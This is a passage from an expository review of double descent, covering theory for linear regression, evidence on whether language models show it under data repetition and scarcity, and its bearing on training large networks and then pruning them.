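Now the largest model has the lowest test error with or without the penalty. The peak is also about four times as high as before, although the instrument is no noisier. Features left out of the model act as noise, so the formula adds their signal to σ². *Deep Double Descent* treated wrong labels as a stand-in for data that a model is badly suited to. For linear regression with independent features, wrong labels and this poor match between model and data are mathematically equivalent.

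Whether hidden features favour the larger model depends on how quickly extra features reveal the signal. Hastie and colleagues let the hidden share of the signal shrink as (1 + g)^−a. With a = 1.5, the first 100 features leave 35% of the signal hidden, and the best overparameterised model, with about 350 parameters, has an error of 4.3, against 4.9 for the best underparameterised one. With a = 5, the first 100 features leave only 3% hidden, and a model with about 41 parameters has an error of 2.2, against 3.5 for the best overparameterised model.

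Structured data can help the larger model more. In what Hastie and colleagues call a latent space model, a few hidden quantities determine the outcome, and each feature is a noisy measurement of a mixture of them. As features are added, their errors average out. Past the threshold, test error falls steadily and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many parameters. The signal lies along the directions in which the data vary most, so the minimum-norm solution keeps it. Photographs and text plausibly have this structure, which would make the latent space model a better guide to neural networks than a model with isotropic data.

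Results for linear models may not apply to all neural networks. Hastie and colleagues point to a regime called lazy training, in which a very wide network's parameters barely move from their random starting values, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. They also proved that features from one kind of random single-layer network give exactly the isotropic formulas. But in most useful networks the features change during training, which the formulas do not cover.

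### Fitting noise without much harm

With 1,000 parameters, the isotropic model fits all 100 noisy outcomes exactly, but the noise adds only 0.1 to its test error. Almost all its error comes from lost signal. If the data have a structure that preserves the signal, as in the latent space model, very little error remains from either noise or lost signal, which is called benign overfitting.

Benign overfitting drew wide attention in 2016, when Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks able to memorise random labels still generalise well when the labels are real. They concluded that understanding deep learning would require rethinking generalisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees, partly because much older kinds of model do the same. He shows that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method without a neural network, can fit CIFAR-10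 images exactly even as more of their labels are made wrong, and that its accuracy on new images declines gradually rather than collapsing. He also credits Bartlett and colleagues with showing in 2020 that linear regression can overfit benignly.

### A penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training error. Weight decay is the equivalent in neural networks. Least squares multiplies by 1/s, which causes the peak in test error when s is small. Ridge regression instead multiplies by s/(s² + λ), which cannot exceed 1/(2√λ), however small s becomes.

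For isotropic data, Nakkiran and colleagues showed that the best regularization strength is λ = pσ²/r². In the first table's setting, with 100 parameters, λ is 20, so the multiplier cannot exceed 0.11. The excess error drops from 9.0 to 1.6 at 90 parameters and from 10.5 to 2.0 at 110.

They prove that more data never hurts if the penalty is optimal. At the best λ, the excess error is a sum with one term per direction, σ²/(s² + λ). Adding a sample adds a row to the data matrix, and by a classical theorem no singular value s shrinks, so each term stays the same or falls. A similar argument covers model size when larger models use more of a fixed set of features, which is why the values in the last column of the table with 200 features keep falling from top to bottom.

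The theorem can fail when its assumptions don't hold. In Nakkiran and colleagues' counterexample, 98% of samples carry a clean signal in one feature, and 2% carry pure noise of ±20 in another. The same penalty applies to both features, and going from one sample to two raises the error slightly, from just under 8.16 to just over 8.17. They conjecture that this does not happen with correlated Gaussian features, and their numerical checks support the conjecture, but they have not proved it. Without a penalty, correlated features can produce two peaks. In their example with 30 features, 15 of which vary much more than the rest, error peaks at 15 samples and again at 30.

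We can tune the penalty without knowing r² or σ² by using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a sample and tests on it. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for isotropic data, this finds a penalty that does as well as the optimal one when n and p are large. There is no formula for the best penalty in networks, and in Nakkiran and colleagues' image networks the best weight decay varied with width. The best penalty is not always positive. In the latent space model, very large models do best with λ close to zero, because the noise in the features already acts as a penalty.

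### One axis or two?

Researchers broadly agree on this algebra but disagree about what the double descent curve means, especially whether it shows that classical statistics was wrong about complexity.

Curth and colleagues think the curve puts two kinds of complexity on one axis. They prove that a minimum-norm fit is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step condenses the p features into n combinations without using the outcomes, and the second fits n parameters to those combinations by ordinary least squares. Past the threshold, extra features therefore only improve the combinations. In their experiments with random features, this improvement took the form of larger singular values, especially among the smallest.

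If they are right, the peak should occur wherever the model switches from fitting more combinations to improving them. They tested this by fitting fewer than n combinations and then adding features. The peak moved or vanished, and error could fall a second time in models that never fitted their training data exactly. By switching back and forth, they produced several peaks. This is strong evidence that an exact fit does not cause the second fall, at least in linear regression.

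All the models they study predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. In place of the parameter count, they use an effective number of parameters, which is the number of training samples, n, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. A method that averages the outcomes of the five nearest of 100 training samples gives each of the five a weight of 1/5, so the squared weights sum to 1/5 and the effective number is 20.

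In linear regression, the sum of squared weights times σ² is also the error from noise, so the first table can be converted directly. The model with 110 parameters has an effective number of 1,000, while the model with 1,000 parameters has 11. Write v for the error from noise. Past the threshold, the excess error in that table is then

5/(1 + v) + v

As v grows, the first term falls and the second rises, which is the classical trade-off between bias and variance. As a model grows, it moves from right to left along this U-shaped curve.

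So the curve does fold back into a U, as Curth and colleagues report. But this is less surprising than it looks, because v is on both axes, which makes the new measure of complexity a rescaled part of the error it is meant to explain. The measure also does not determine the error, since models with 50 and with 200 parameters both have an effective number of 100 but have errors of 1.0 and 3.5. It may still be useful for choosing between models, because it needs no labels for the new inputs. Among boosted-tree models that all fitted their training data, those with lower effective numbers tended to have lower test error.

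Curth and colleagues also give a reason, beyond those of Belkin and colleagues, why statisticians overlooked the second fall in test error. Classical work often measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the outcomes. All models that fit the training data exactly make the same predictions at those inputs, so their error there cannot depend on their size.

### A preference for simple solutions

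Wilson argues more broadly that a model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalise if it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data. He calls this a soft inductive bias, and the minimum-norm rule is one example. Another is a penalty on each term of a high-degree polynomial that grows with the term's degree. The penalised polynomial fits a line if the data lie on one, and uses higher terms only when the data require them. In his tests on three problems, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a parabola and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

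He maintains that theory decades old already covers this. For errors measured between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

P is the probability we assign to the trained model before seeing the data. If the model compresses to C bits, we can choose P so that ln(1/P) is at most about 0.69 × C. The number of parameters does not appear in the limit. For a network that fits 50,000 pictures perfectly, with δ = 5%, the limit on test error is about 26% if the network compresses to 10,000 bits. If it needs a million bits, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. Wilson cites a limit of 16.6% for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters.

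If this account is right, larger networks past the threshold should compress better than smaller ones with the same training error. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that found this. He also reports that in a ResNet18, effective dimensionality increases up to the threshold and then decreases. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of directions in which changing the parameters sharply raises the loss.

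Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality cannot explain the peak in linear regression. Without a penalty, it equals the number of non-zero singular values, which stays at n past the threshold. With a fixed penalty, it still cannot fall, because adding a feature never shrinks a singular value. Wilson does show a linear model in which it falls, which suggests that the outcome depends on how one scales the features. The objection weakens the case for this measure but does not affect the argument from compression.

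The larger gap is that the bound shows that a compressible network will generalise, but not why training should find one. Wilson suggests that simple solutions occupy a rapidly growing share of the space of good fits as networks get larger, so almost any search will land on one. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low, and got test results competitive with normal training. He says it is an open question why larger models tend towards simple solutions.

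### Choosing one model or averaging many

Cheng and Spiegel also start from compression, but they compress the data rather than the model. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because encoding an outcome it gave probability q takes −log q units. Universal compression is the study of how much longer the encoding becomes when we don't know which member of a family of models produced the data.

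They prove that a trained model's excess loss is at most the sum of four terms. The first arises if no member of the family matches the truth. The second is the unavoidable loss from not knowing which member is right. The third comes from a poor prior, meaning the weight that each member gets before any data arrive. The fourth comes from using the single best-fitting member instead of averaging over all of them, weighted by the prior and by how well they fit.

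The unavoidable penalty cannot fall as the model family grows, so it cannot produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel attribute the peak largely to the penalty for choosing a single model, and so predict that averaging will remove most of it. In the earlier experiment with entirely random labels, the unavoidable penalty was zero, and single networks near the threshold had a loss 6.4 higher than the average.

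That comparison changes two things, because the averaged networks also had a Gaussian prior on their parameters, which acts like weight decay, while the single networks had no weight decay. A further test averaged ordinary networks without the prior. With 20% wrong labels, averaging at least 32 networks was enough to make test error fall steadily with size. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 shrank the peak but did not remove it. Averaging therefore matters, though it may not account for the whole 6.4. Cheng and Spiegel also acknowledge that their four costs only set an upper limit on the loss, and that they do not know how close this limit is for deep networks.

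In linear regression, their explanation is equivalent to the one based on penalties, because averaging over all parameter settings with a suitable Gaussian prior gives the same predictions as ridge regression with λ = pσ²/r². The extra error from choosing a single model is then the difference between the error without a penalty and the error with the best penalty. In the first table's setting, this difference is 0.3 at 50 parameters, 8.5 at 110 and 0.02 at 1,000.

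In all three accounts, the peak reflects extreme sensitivity to noise in the training data, and complexity is measured by something other than the number of parameters. The second fall in error is also compatible with older theory in all three. They could all be right, because their predictions concern different experiments. Curth and colleagues' account has passed its tests, but none of those tests involved deep networks. There is evidence from deep networks for Wilson's account and for Cheng and Spiegel's, but neither predicts how high the peak will be or how far error will fall after it.

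The role of the training method is less settled. In linear regression, gradient descent selects the minimum-norm solution, and a method that picked a different exact fit could do far worse. Wilson thinks the choice of method matters little in deep networks, because most solutions that fit the data generalise well. If that is right, larger networks should generalise well under almost any reasonable training method; otherwise, the benefit of extra parameters depends on how developers train the network.

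## Do large language models show double descent?

Double descent generally does not appear when researchers train language models of many sizes and plot the loss. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make this point in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, citing Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues as examples. They add that it is generally absent from scaling studies of vision transformers, which apply the same type of network to images. They class double descent as an edge case, a surprising effect that researchers can produce in experiments but practitioners rarely encounter.

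They suggest two reasons. Developers regularise their models, both deliberately and through habits such as early stopping, and this flattens the peak. Parameter count may also be a poor measure of complexity, as both had argued earlier with Curth. A simpler reason, for most large language models, is that they never come near the interpolation threshold.

### Far from an exact fit

A language model would have to give every correct token a probability close to 100% to fit its training text exactly, but Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 corresponds to a probability of about 14%.

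Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much text a model can memorise. They trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences contain no pattern, so a model can only beat guessing by memorising them. The amount memorised rose with the amount of data until it hit a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the ceiling only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. (These are lower bounds, since better training might store more.)

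At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters can hold about 250 billion bits. A loss of 1.97 nats is 2.84 bits per token, so memorising the unpredictable part of its 1.4 trillion training tokens would take about 4 trillion bits, sixteen times what the model can hold. For a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, it would take well over a thousand times the model's capacity. A model could hold all of the unpredictable part only if it were trained on no more than roughly 1.3 tokens per parameter.

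Gopher, with about one token per parameter, was near that balance. But it made only about one pass through its training text, whereas Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on small data sets. In a single pass, each batch of text is new to the model, so the training loss is in effect a test loss, and the two are unlikely to diverge.

When larger language models improve as the scaling laws predict, they are usually still on the first descent of the curve, to the left of the threshold, where classical statistics also expects extra parameters to help. Their improvement is therefore not evidence of a second descent.

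Morris and colleagues produced a peak with real text by making the data set small. They trained models of a fixed size on increasing numbers of 64-token passages from the web. Test loss got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then dropped rapidly once the training set exceeded it, a pattern called sample-wise double descent. An ordinary training run uses much more text than the model can hold, so it lies far beyond that peak.

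Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, studied the peak mathematically in a linear model where most features are zero in most examples, much as a rare word is missing from most texts. The model can learn only about features that occur at least once in training, and test loss peaks where the number of parameters matches the number of those features. At the sparsity they plot, 10,000 examples contain about 177 such features, so the peak is near 177 parameters rather than 10,000.

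Loss follows a scaling law on both sides of this peak. Sous and Winer attribute the peak to fitting without regularisation, not to the scaling law itself. They also prove that the best model for a fixed compute budget always has fewer parameters than training examples. But in their formulas, the best size and the position of the peak grow at the same rate, so more compute does not move the best model proportionally further from the peak. They checked the theory on linear models and a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, but not on transformers.

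### Too many parameters for the text

When fresh text runs short, developers have to use fewer tokens per parameter or train on the same text several times. Either choice brings a model closer to an exact fit, and test loss can then rise in several ways:

- It can peak at some model size and fall again for larger models, which is double descent in the usual sense.
- It can peak at some number of repeats and recover with more.
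- It can rise and stay high, which is plain overfitting.

Papers on repeated data sometimes use the term "double descent" for all three.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, repeating the whole data set each time. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe what happens with more passes, they replaced the token count in the loss formula with an effective count:

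D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text in fresh tokens, and sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

Once a model is larger than its data warrants, their formula also discounts extra parameters, about three times as fast as it discounts extra passes over the data, so it favours extra passes. Galactica, a language model trained mainly on scientific text, had 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens. By their formula, the best use of the same compute would have been 40 billion parameters and 12.75 passes.

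In this formula, extra parameters and passes can stop reducing the loss but never increase it, though in the experiments they sometimes did. With 100 million tokens, models of more than 2 billion parameters had significantly higher loss than models of 200 million to 1 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues report no second fall in loss at larger sizes. These models had read the tokens only once, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the rise to poorly chosen training settings and expect that better regularisation would prevent it.

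They did find double descent over training time. Several models trained on 100 million tokens got worse at around 200 passes through the data and then improved again. The team removed most of these runs before fitting the formula, because under that formula loss never rises with more passes.

Later work has tried to account for the harm from repeating data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) repeats the criticism that too many passes raise the loss in practice. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add a separate overfitting penalty, which grows with both repetition and model size, to the Chinchilla formula. Beyond a threshold that depends on the data, their formula favours more parameters over more passes, unlike that of Muennighoff and colleagues.

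Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter one even after tuning, a clear case of ordinary overfitting as model size grows. At 3.6 bits per parameter, both models had more than enough capacity to memorise their 200 million training tokens. By that measure, both were past the threshold where a second descent should begin, but none appeared. This doesn't rule out a second descent, because tuning the number of passes can stop training before the model fits the data exactly, and the team trained no model larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

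Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, used far less text, about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. They trained 12-layer transformers of many widths for up to 50 passes over the text. Some were autoregressive models, the usual kind, which predict each token from the ones before it. The others were text diffusion models, which learn to restore randomly masked tokens.

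Test loss peaked at a width of about 400 in the autoregressive models and 600 in the diffusion models. It stayed high in wider models, with no pronounced second fall. So despite the paper's title, its main finding about model size is closer to ordinary overfitting than to double descent. Fraij and Dauncey suggest that language models may not show the pronounced second descent seen in image classifiers. But they used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found much too weak for heavily overparameterised models. Early stopping removed the peak in both kinds of model.

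The researchers had hoped to use the curves to compare how well the two kinds of model learn from limited text. The best autoregressive model reached a loss of 6.58 bits per token after 18 passes through the text, and the best diffusion model reached 7.08 after 31. The diffusion figure is only an upper limit, so the real gap may be smaller. When both kinds trained for all 50 passes, diffusion models did better at widths above 200 because they overfitted less.

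Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite overall ranking in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. The results may be compatible if diffusion models need many passes over the training data to show their advantage, but one very small collection of plays is weak evidence for either ranking.

### Repeating a small part of the text many times

Large text collections also contain accidental duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat the parts they consider best. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied such repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, usually drawing 90% from text that appeared once and 10% from a small repeated portion.

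The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times did the most harm, making it perform almost as badly as a model with 340 million. The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated portion approached zero.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with rough numbers. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0, one with 400 million has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. Suppose the larger model gives up half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth. Its average training loss is then

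0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours memorisation even though the model gets worse on new text. With few repeats, the repeated portion is too large to memorise. With very many, it is so small that memorising it takes little capacity.

Repeated training text harmed some abilities more than the rise in test loss suggested. When repeated text made up 3% of the tokens, the most harmful number of repeats raised test loss as much as making the model 1.15 times smaller. The same number of repeats reduced the model's ability to continue a passage that had already appeared several times in its input as much as making the model three times smaller.

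The team also found double descent over training time. With 90% repeated data, test loss in some runs fell, rose and fell again, while with 50% it had a long plateau instead of a rise. The effect of model size was milder. At 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about 0.55 times their size trained without repeated data, and a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. By these figures, the larger model still did better, so repetition hurt mid-sized models most but did not create a peak in test loss as model size increased.

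Chudnovsky and colleagues revisited the question, scaling the amount of training text to each model's size. They kept the repeated share at a tenth of the tokens, so more repeats meant a smaller pool of documents. The smallest of their six models, with 34 million parameters, did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens. The largest, with 344 million, did worst with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. In that case, the repeated tokens took up a tenth of the compute but wasted a third of the total, so the model would have done better without them.

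These peaks are broad and fairly shallow. The median peak was only 1.8% above the higher of the curve's two ends, and in some experiments the recovery at high repeat counts was weak. The worst repeat count fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, as N^−0.96, and hardly depended on training length. Extended to 10 billion parameters, this trend would put the worst case at about six repeats. At 62 billion, the worst case would be a single reading of the data, which is no repetition, so the trend cannot continue that far.

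Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression that could use only some of the relevant features. The hidden features contribute the same amount to every copy of an example. The regression can fit that contribution as if it were a real pattern, and more copies give it more weight. The peak in repeat count therefore does not depend on anything specific to transformers or language.

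| Study | What the team varied | What happened to test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Model size | Rose for the largest models, no second fall reported |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Passes over all the text | Rose at about 200 passes, then fell |
| Kim and colleagues | Model size, usual weight decay | Rose for the largest model, no second fall |
| Fraij and Dauncey | Model width | Peaked, then stayed high |
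| Hernandez and colleagues | Repeats of a small portion | Peaked, then recovered |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | Repeats of a small portion | Peaked, then partly recovered |
| Morris and colleagues | Amount of text | Peaked near the model's capacity, then fell |

None of these studies found a clear second fall as language models grew. The closest case is the translation transformers in *Deep Double Descent*. There is much better evidence for a peak as training data is repeated more often, but that is a reason to be careful with duplicated data and doesn't support building larger models.

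### Getting more out of scarce text

Larger models can still help when text is scarce, provided the regularisation is strong enough. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and number of passes. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The last value is about 30 times the usual 0.1. Loss then fell steadily with size, as the theory of optimal regularisation predicts for linear regression:

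loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model halves the part of the loss above 3.43, but little of that part is left. At 1.4 billion parameters it is already down to about 0.04. The team fitted three constants to only four model sizes, so the exponent is uncertain, although the estimated floor varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds.

Other studies also report gains from regularisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive models with random masking, a technique from diffusion models, and estimate that it helped as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

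Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement by averaging the outputs of an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training data. The first row below is the best result with the usual weight decay, and the others are estimated limits.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
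| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The individual models cannot be too small, though, because even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would not beat that limit. The best settings for a large ensemble used more passes over the data and weaker weight decay than the best for one model. Each member then overfits more, but averaging seems to compensate, as it did in Cheng and Spiegel's image experiments.

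Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure relies on several layers of extrapolation. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard method given 3.75 times as much text.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. To avoid this, the team used distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger model or a group of models. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed it with the original text, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

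Even a single 300-million-parameter model could serve as the teacher. A new model of the same size, trained on text the teacher generated and the original text, roughly matched the 3.43 limit for one model of unlimited size. In this setting, a better final model required more training compute but no larger model at any stage.

The team tested weight decay and ensembles on up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Chinchilla's training text. They also tried ensembles on a more practical task, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens, with previously published settings, averaged 39.2%. Stronger weight decay did not help on this task.

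## Does double descent favour training a large network and then pruning it?

If test error is lowest beyond the peak, a developer who wants a small model faces a dilemma. *Can We Avoid Double Descent in Deep Neural Networks?* (Quétu and Tartaglione, 2023) describes two ways to avoid the peak. The developer can find the right small model, which usually takes a lot of computation, or build an extremely large one, which wastes training resources.

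Pruning means training a large network and then removing most of its weights, the parameters on the connections between its units. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) cites double descent as a reason to compress a large network rather than train one of the compressed size from scratch. It also mentions a question that Zhu and Gupta had taken up in 2017, whether the networks that shrank so well had been far too large, so that training a smaller one would have been enough.

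Training a large network and then pruning it could produce a more accurate small network than training a small one from the start, but still use far more compute.

### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Removing nearly all of them at once can ruin the network, so researchers usually work in rounds:

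1. Train the full network.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero and keep them there.
3. Rewind the surviving weights to the values they had at the start of training, or soon after it.
4. Train the thinned network again, then go back to step 2.

After one round of pruning, 80% of the weights remain, after two rounds 64%, and after ten about 11%. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a variant in which the surviving weights keep their trained values and only the learning-rate schedule restarts.

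Frankle and Carbin introduced this procedure in 2019 to test their lottery ticket hypothesis. The hypothesis, as *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) states it, is that a randomly initialised dense network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from its original starting values, in at most the same number of steps. Such a subnetwork is called a "winning ticket".

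If the hypothesis is right, a large network could be trained without most of its weights, provided someone could identify the right ones in advance. The procedure above cannot identify them in advance, because it finds the ticket by training the full network first. The original evidence came from small networks, but according to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), later researchers found tickets in larger ones, including transformers, by rewinding to a point several steps into training rather than to the start.

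Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, showed that large networks can be pruned, reset to their initial weights and retrained successfully if the training method is stable enough. These pruned networks, or tickets, returned to the same region of parameter space that the dense network had reached. They concluded that pruning could not have found the tickets without the dense training. The removed weights may therefore have been needed to find the final network, even if it can work without them.

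### When pruning beats fitting a small model

*Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2020) examines whether it is better to train a small model from the start or to train a large one and prune it. For linear regression, the paper derives formulas for the test error of a pruned model when the numbers of samples and features are both large.

One of their examples has three samples for every ten features. All features have the same true parameter, but a tenth of them have 25 times the variance of the rest and so carry most of the signal. The goal is a model that uses only a tenth of the features. Fitting all the features and then pruning gave a lower error than any underparameterised fit, including one that used only the most informative tenth from the start. However, the pruning rule had to account for each feature's variance. Magnitude pruning,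 which uses only the size of the parameters, did worse.

Even when we know which features matter most, a model fitted on those alone can have a higher error than a larger model pruned to the same features because, as in the earlier example with hidden features, whatever it leaves out acts as noise. Take 200 samples and 100 uncorrelated features, with no measurement error. Twenty features carry most of the signal, and the other 80 together contribute a signal with variance 1. If we fit a regression on the best 20 alone, the noise from the other 80 distorts its parameters and adds about 0.11 to its error. A regression on all 100 recovers every parameter exactly. After pruning to the same 20 features, its error is 1.00, compared with 1.11 for the model fitted on 20.

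Measurement noise can reverse this result. Estimating 100 parameters from 200 samples amplifies noise more than estimating 20 does, and in this example the small model performs better once the noise variance exceeds roughly 1.2. The proofs also cover only regression without a penalty on large parameters. A good penalty would help the small model too, and Chang and colleagues leave the best regularisation for pruning to future work.

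Retraining after pruning can do harm when features are uncorrelated, because the dropped features turn back into noise, but it is essential when features are correlated. If ten features are identical, the minimum-norm solution spreads the parameter evenly over all ten, so a model that keeps only one of them predicts a tenth of what it should. Retraining raises the remaining feature's parameter to the full value. Features in neural networks are correlated, so step 4 of the procedure matters there.

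Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks. They trained ResNet-20 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, pruned them to about 28,000, 70,000 or 109,000 weights, and retrained them. Test error followed a double descent as the starting network grew, and for all three targets it was lowest when the starting network was well past the interpolation threshold. With 109,000 weights, the pruned network did about as well as the dense one. However, this compares networks at equal final size, not equal training compute. The wide network took much more compute to train, and retraining it after pruning added to that.

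*Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024) argues theoretically that when the target depends mainly on a few input features, pruning the network to match that sparsity reduces the number of training examples it needs. The analysis covers simple target functions, and whether it extends to training with many gradient steps is still an open question.

### Sparse double descent

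Chang and colleagues varied the size of the starting network. In *Sparse Double Descent* (2022), He, Xie and colleagues instead kept that size fixed and tracked test accuracy as they pruned more weights. They used LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network, on the MNIST handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave 20%, 40% or 80% of the training examples wrong labels and removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round of pruning.

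Accuracy did not simply decline. It went through four phases:

| Phase | Sparsity | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Low | Close to the dense network's | Close to the dense network's |
| Critical | Around the interpolation threshold | About to fall | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | High, generally above 90% | Falling | Rises, often above the dense network's |
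| Collapsed | Extreme | Drops sharply | Drops sharply |

Pruning moves a large network backwards along the double descent curve, from past the threshold back through the peak. In the sweet phase, the network has too few weights left to memorise the wrong labels but enough to keep the real patterns. More label noise moved the critical phase to lower sparsity, just as it moves the usual peak towards larger networks. It also generally moved the sweet phase to higher sparsity.

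The pattern appeared even with random pruning, so the number of remaining weights seems to matter more than which ones remain. It also appeared with every retraining method the team tried. Resetting the surviving weights to new random values sometimes gave better test accuracy than a lottery ticket at the same sparsity, because the critical and sweet phases then came earlier.

He and colleagues tested two explanations. One popular idea is that pruning leads training towards flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. To test this, they restored the removed weights, set to zero, and continued training at a low learning rate. A network in a wide flat region should have stayed there, but this one left the sparse solution and overfitted badly.

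The explanation they prefer is learning distance, the straight-line distance between a network's initial and final weights:

D = √(sum of squared differences between initial and final weights)

Earlier work had suggested that a network has to move far from its starting point to memorise noisy labels. For LeNet on MNIST, this distance, D, peaked about where test accuracy was lowest and fell as accuracy recovered. On CIFAR, accuracy dipped without a comparable peak in D. He and colleagues suggest that this is because multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes D but not the output of such a network. That may be right, but it also makes D a doubtful measure of what the network has learned. They describe the link between D and test accuracy as a correlation and leave a proof for later.

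The evidence for sparse double descent comes from small image networks, mostly with artificial label noise. Without added noise, He and colleagues saw no clear effect for ResNet-18 on either CIFAR dataset. Even with noise, the dip in test accuracy comes largely from training too long. When they used each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy, accuracy dropped only slightly in the critical phase.

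A similar pattern can appear without artificial noise. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (Quétu and Milovanović, 2023) found it on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with real mistakes by human labellers. But *DSD²* (Quétu and Tartaglione, 2023) found no dip on ImageNet or Flowers-102. The ImageNet result is unsurprising, because the networks were too small to fit all the training pictures and so started on the other side of the threshold. But on Flowers-102, which had only 1,020 training pictures, the networks overfitted heavily and pruning still did not produce a second peak in error.

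### Getting rid of the dip

A developer who prunes until accuracy starts to fall will stop in the critical phase and miss the better network that further pruning would produce. Quétu and Tartaglione wanted to remove the dip in accuracy so that this simple stopping rule would work again.

They first tried weight decay, which turned the dip into a plateau for LeNet on MNIST. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the dip remained at every noise level they tried, from 10% to 50%. They then raised the penalty much further on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, until the network could no longer learn the whole training set, but the peak still did not disappear entirely. *DSD²* reports that dropout, data augmentation and a penalty on absolute weight values did not solve the problem on CIFAR-100 either.

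Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues had more success with image networks, but they tuned the weight decay for each width, while Quétu and Tartaglione kept a single value throughout each pruning run. Quétu and Tartaglione's result is therefore good evidence that one fixed penalty isn't enough, but weaker evidence that no penalty would be enough.

Quétu and Milovanović found that strong weight decay did work for a small vision transformer, but the network then tolerated less pruning. On CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, the full pruning run reached 74.5% accuracy at 99.3% sparsity and took 444 PFLOP (one PFLOP is 10^15 operations). With strong weight decay, the best network reached 71.5% accuracy at 86.6% sparsity and took 193 PFLOP. They estimated that the two runs emitted 564 and 245 grams of CO2 respectively, so the environmental impact of these experiments was tiny.

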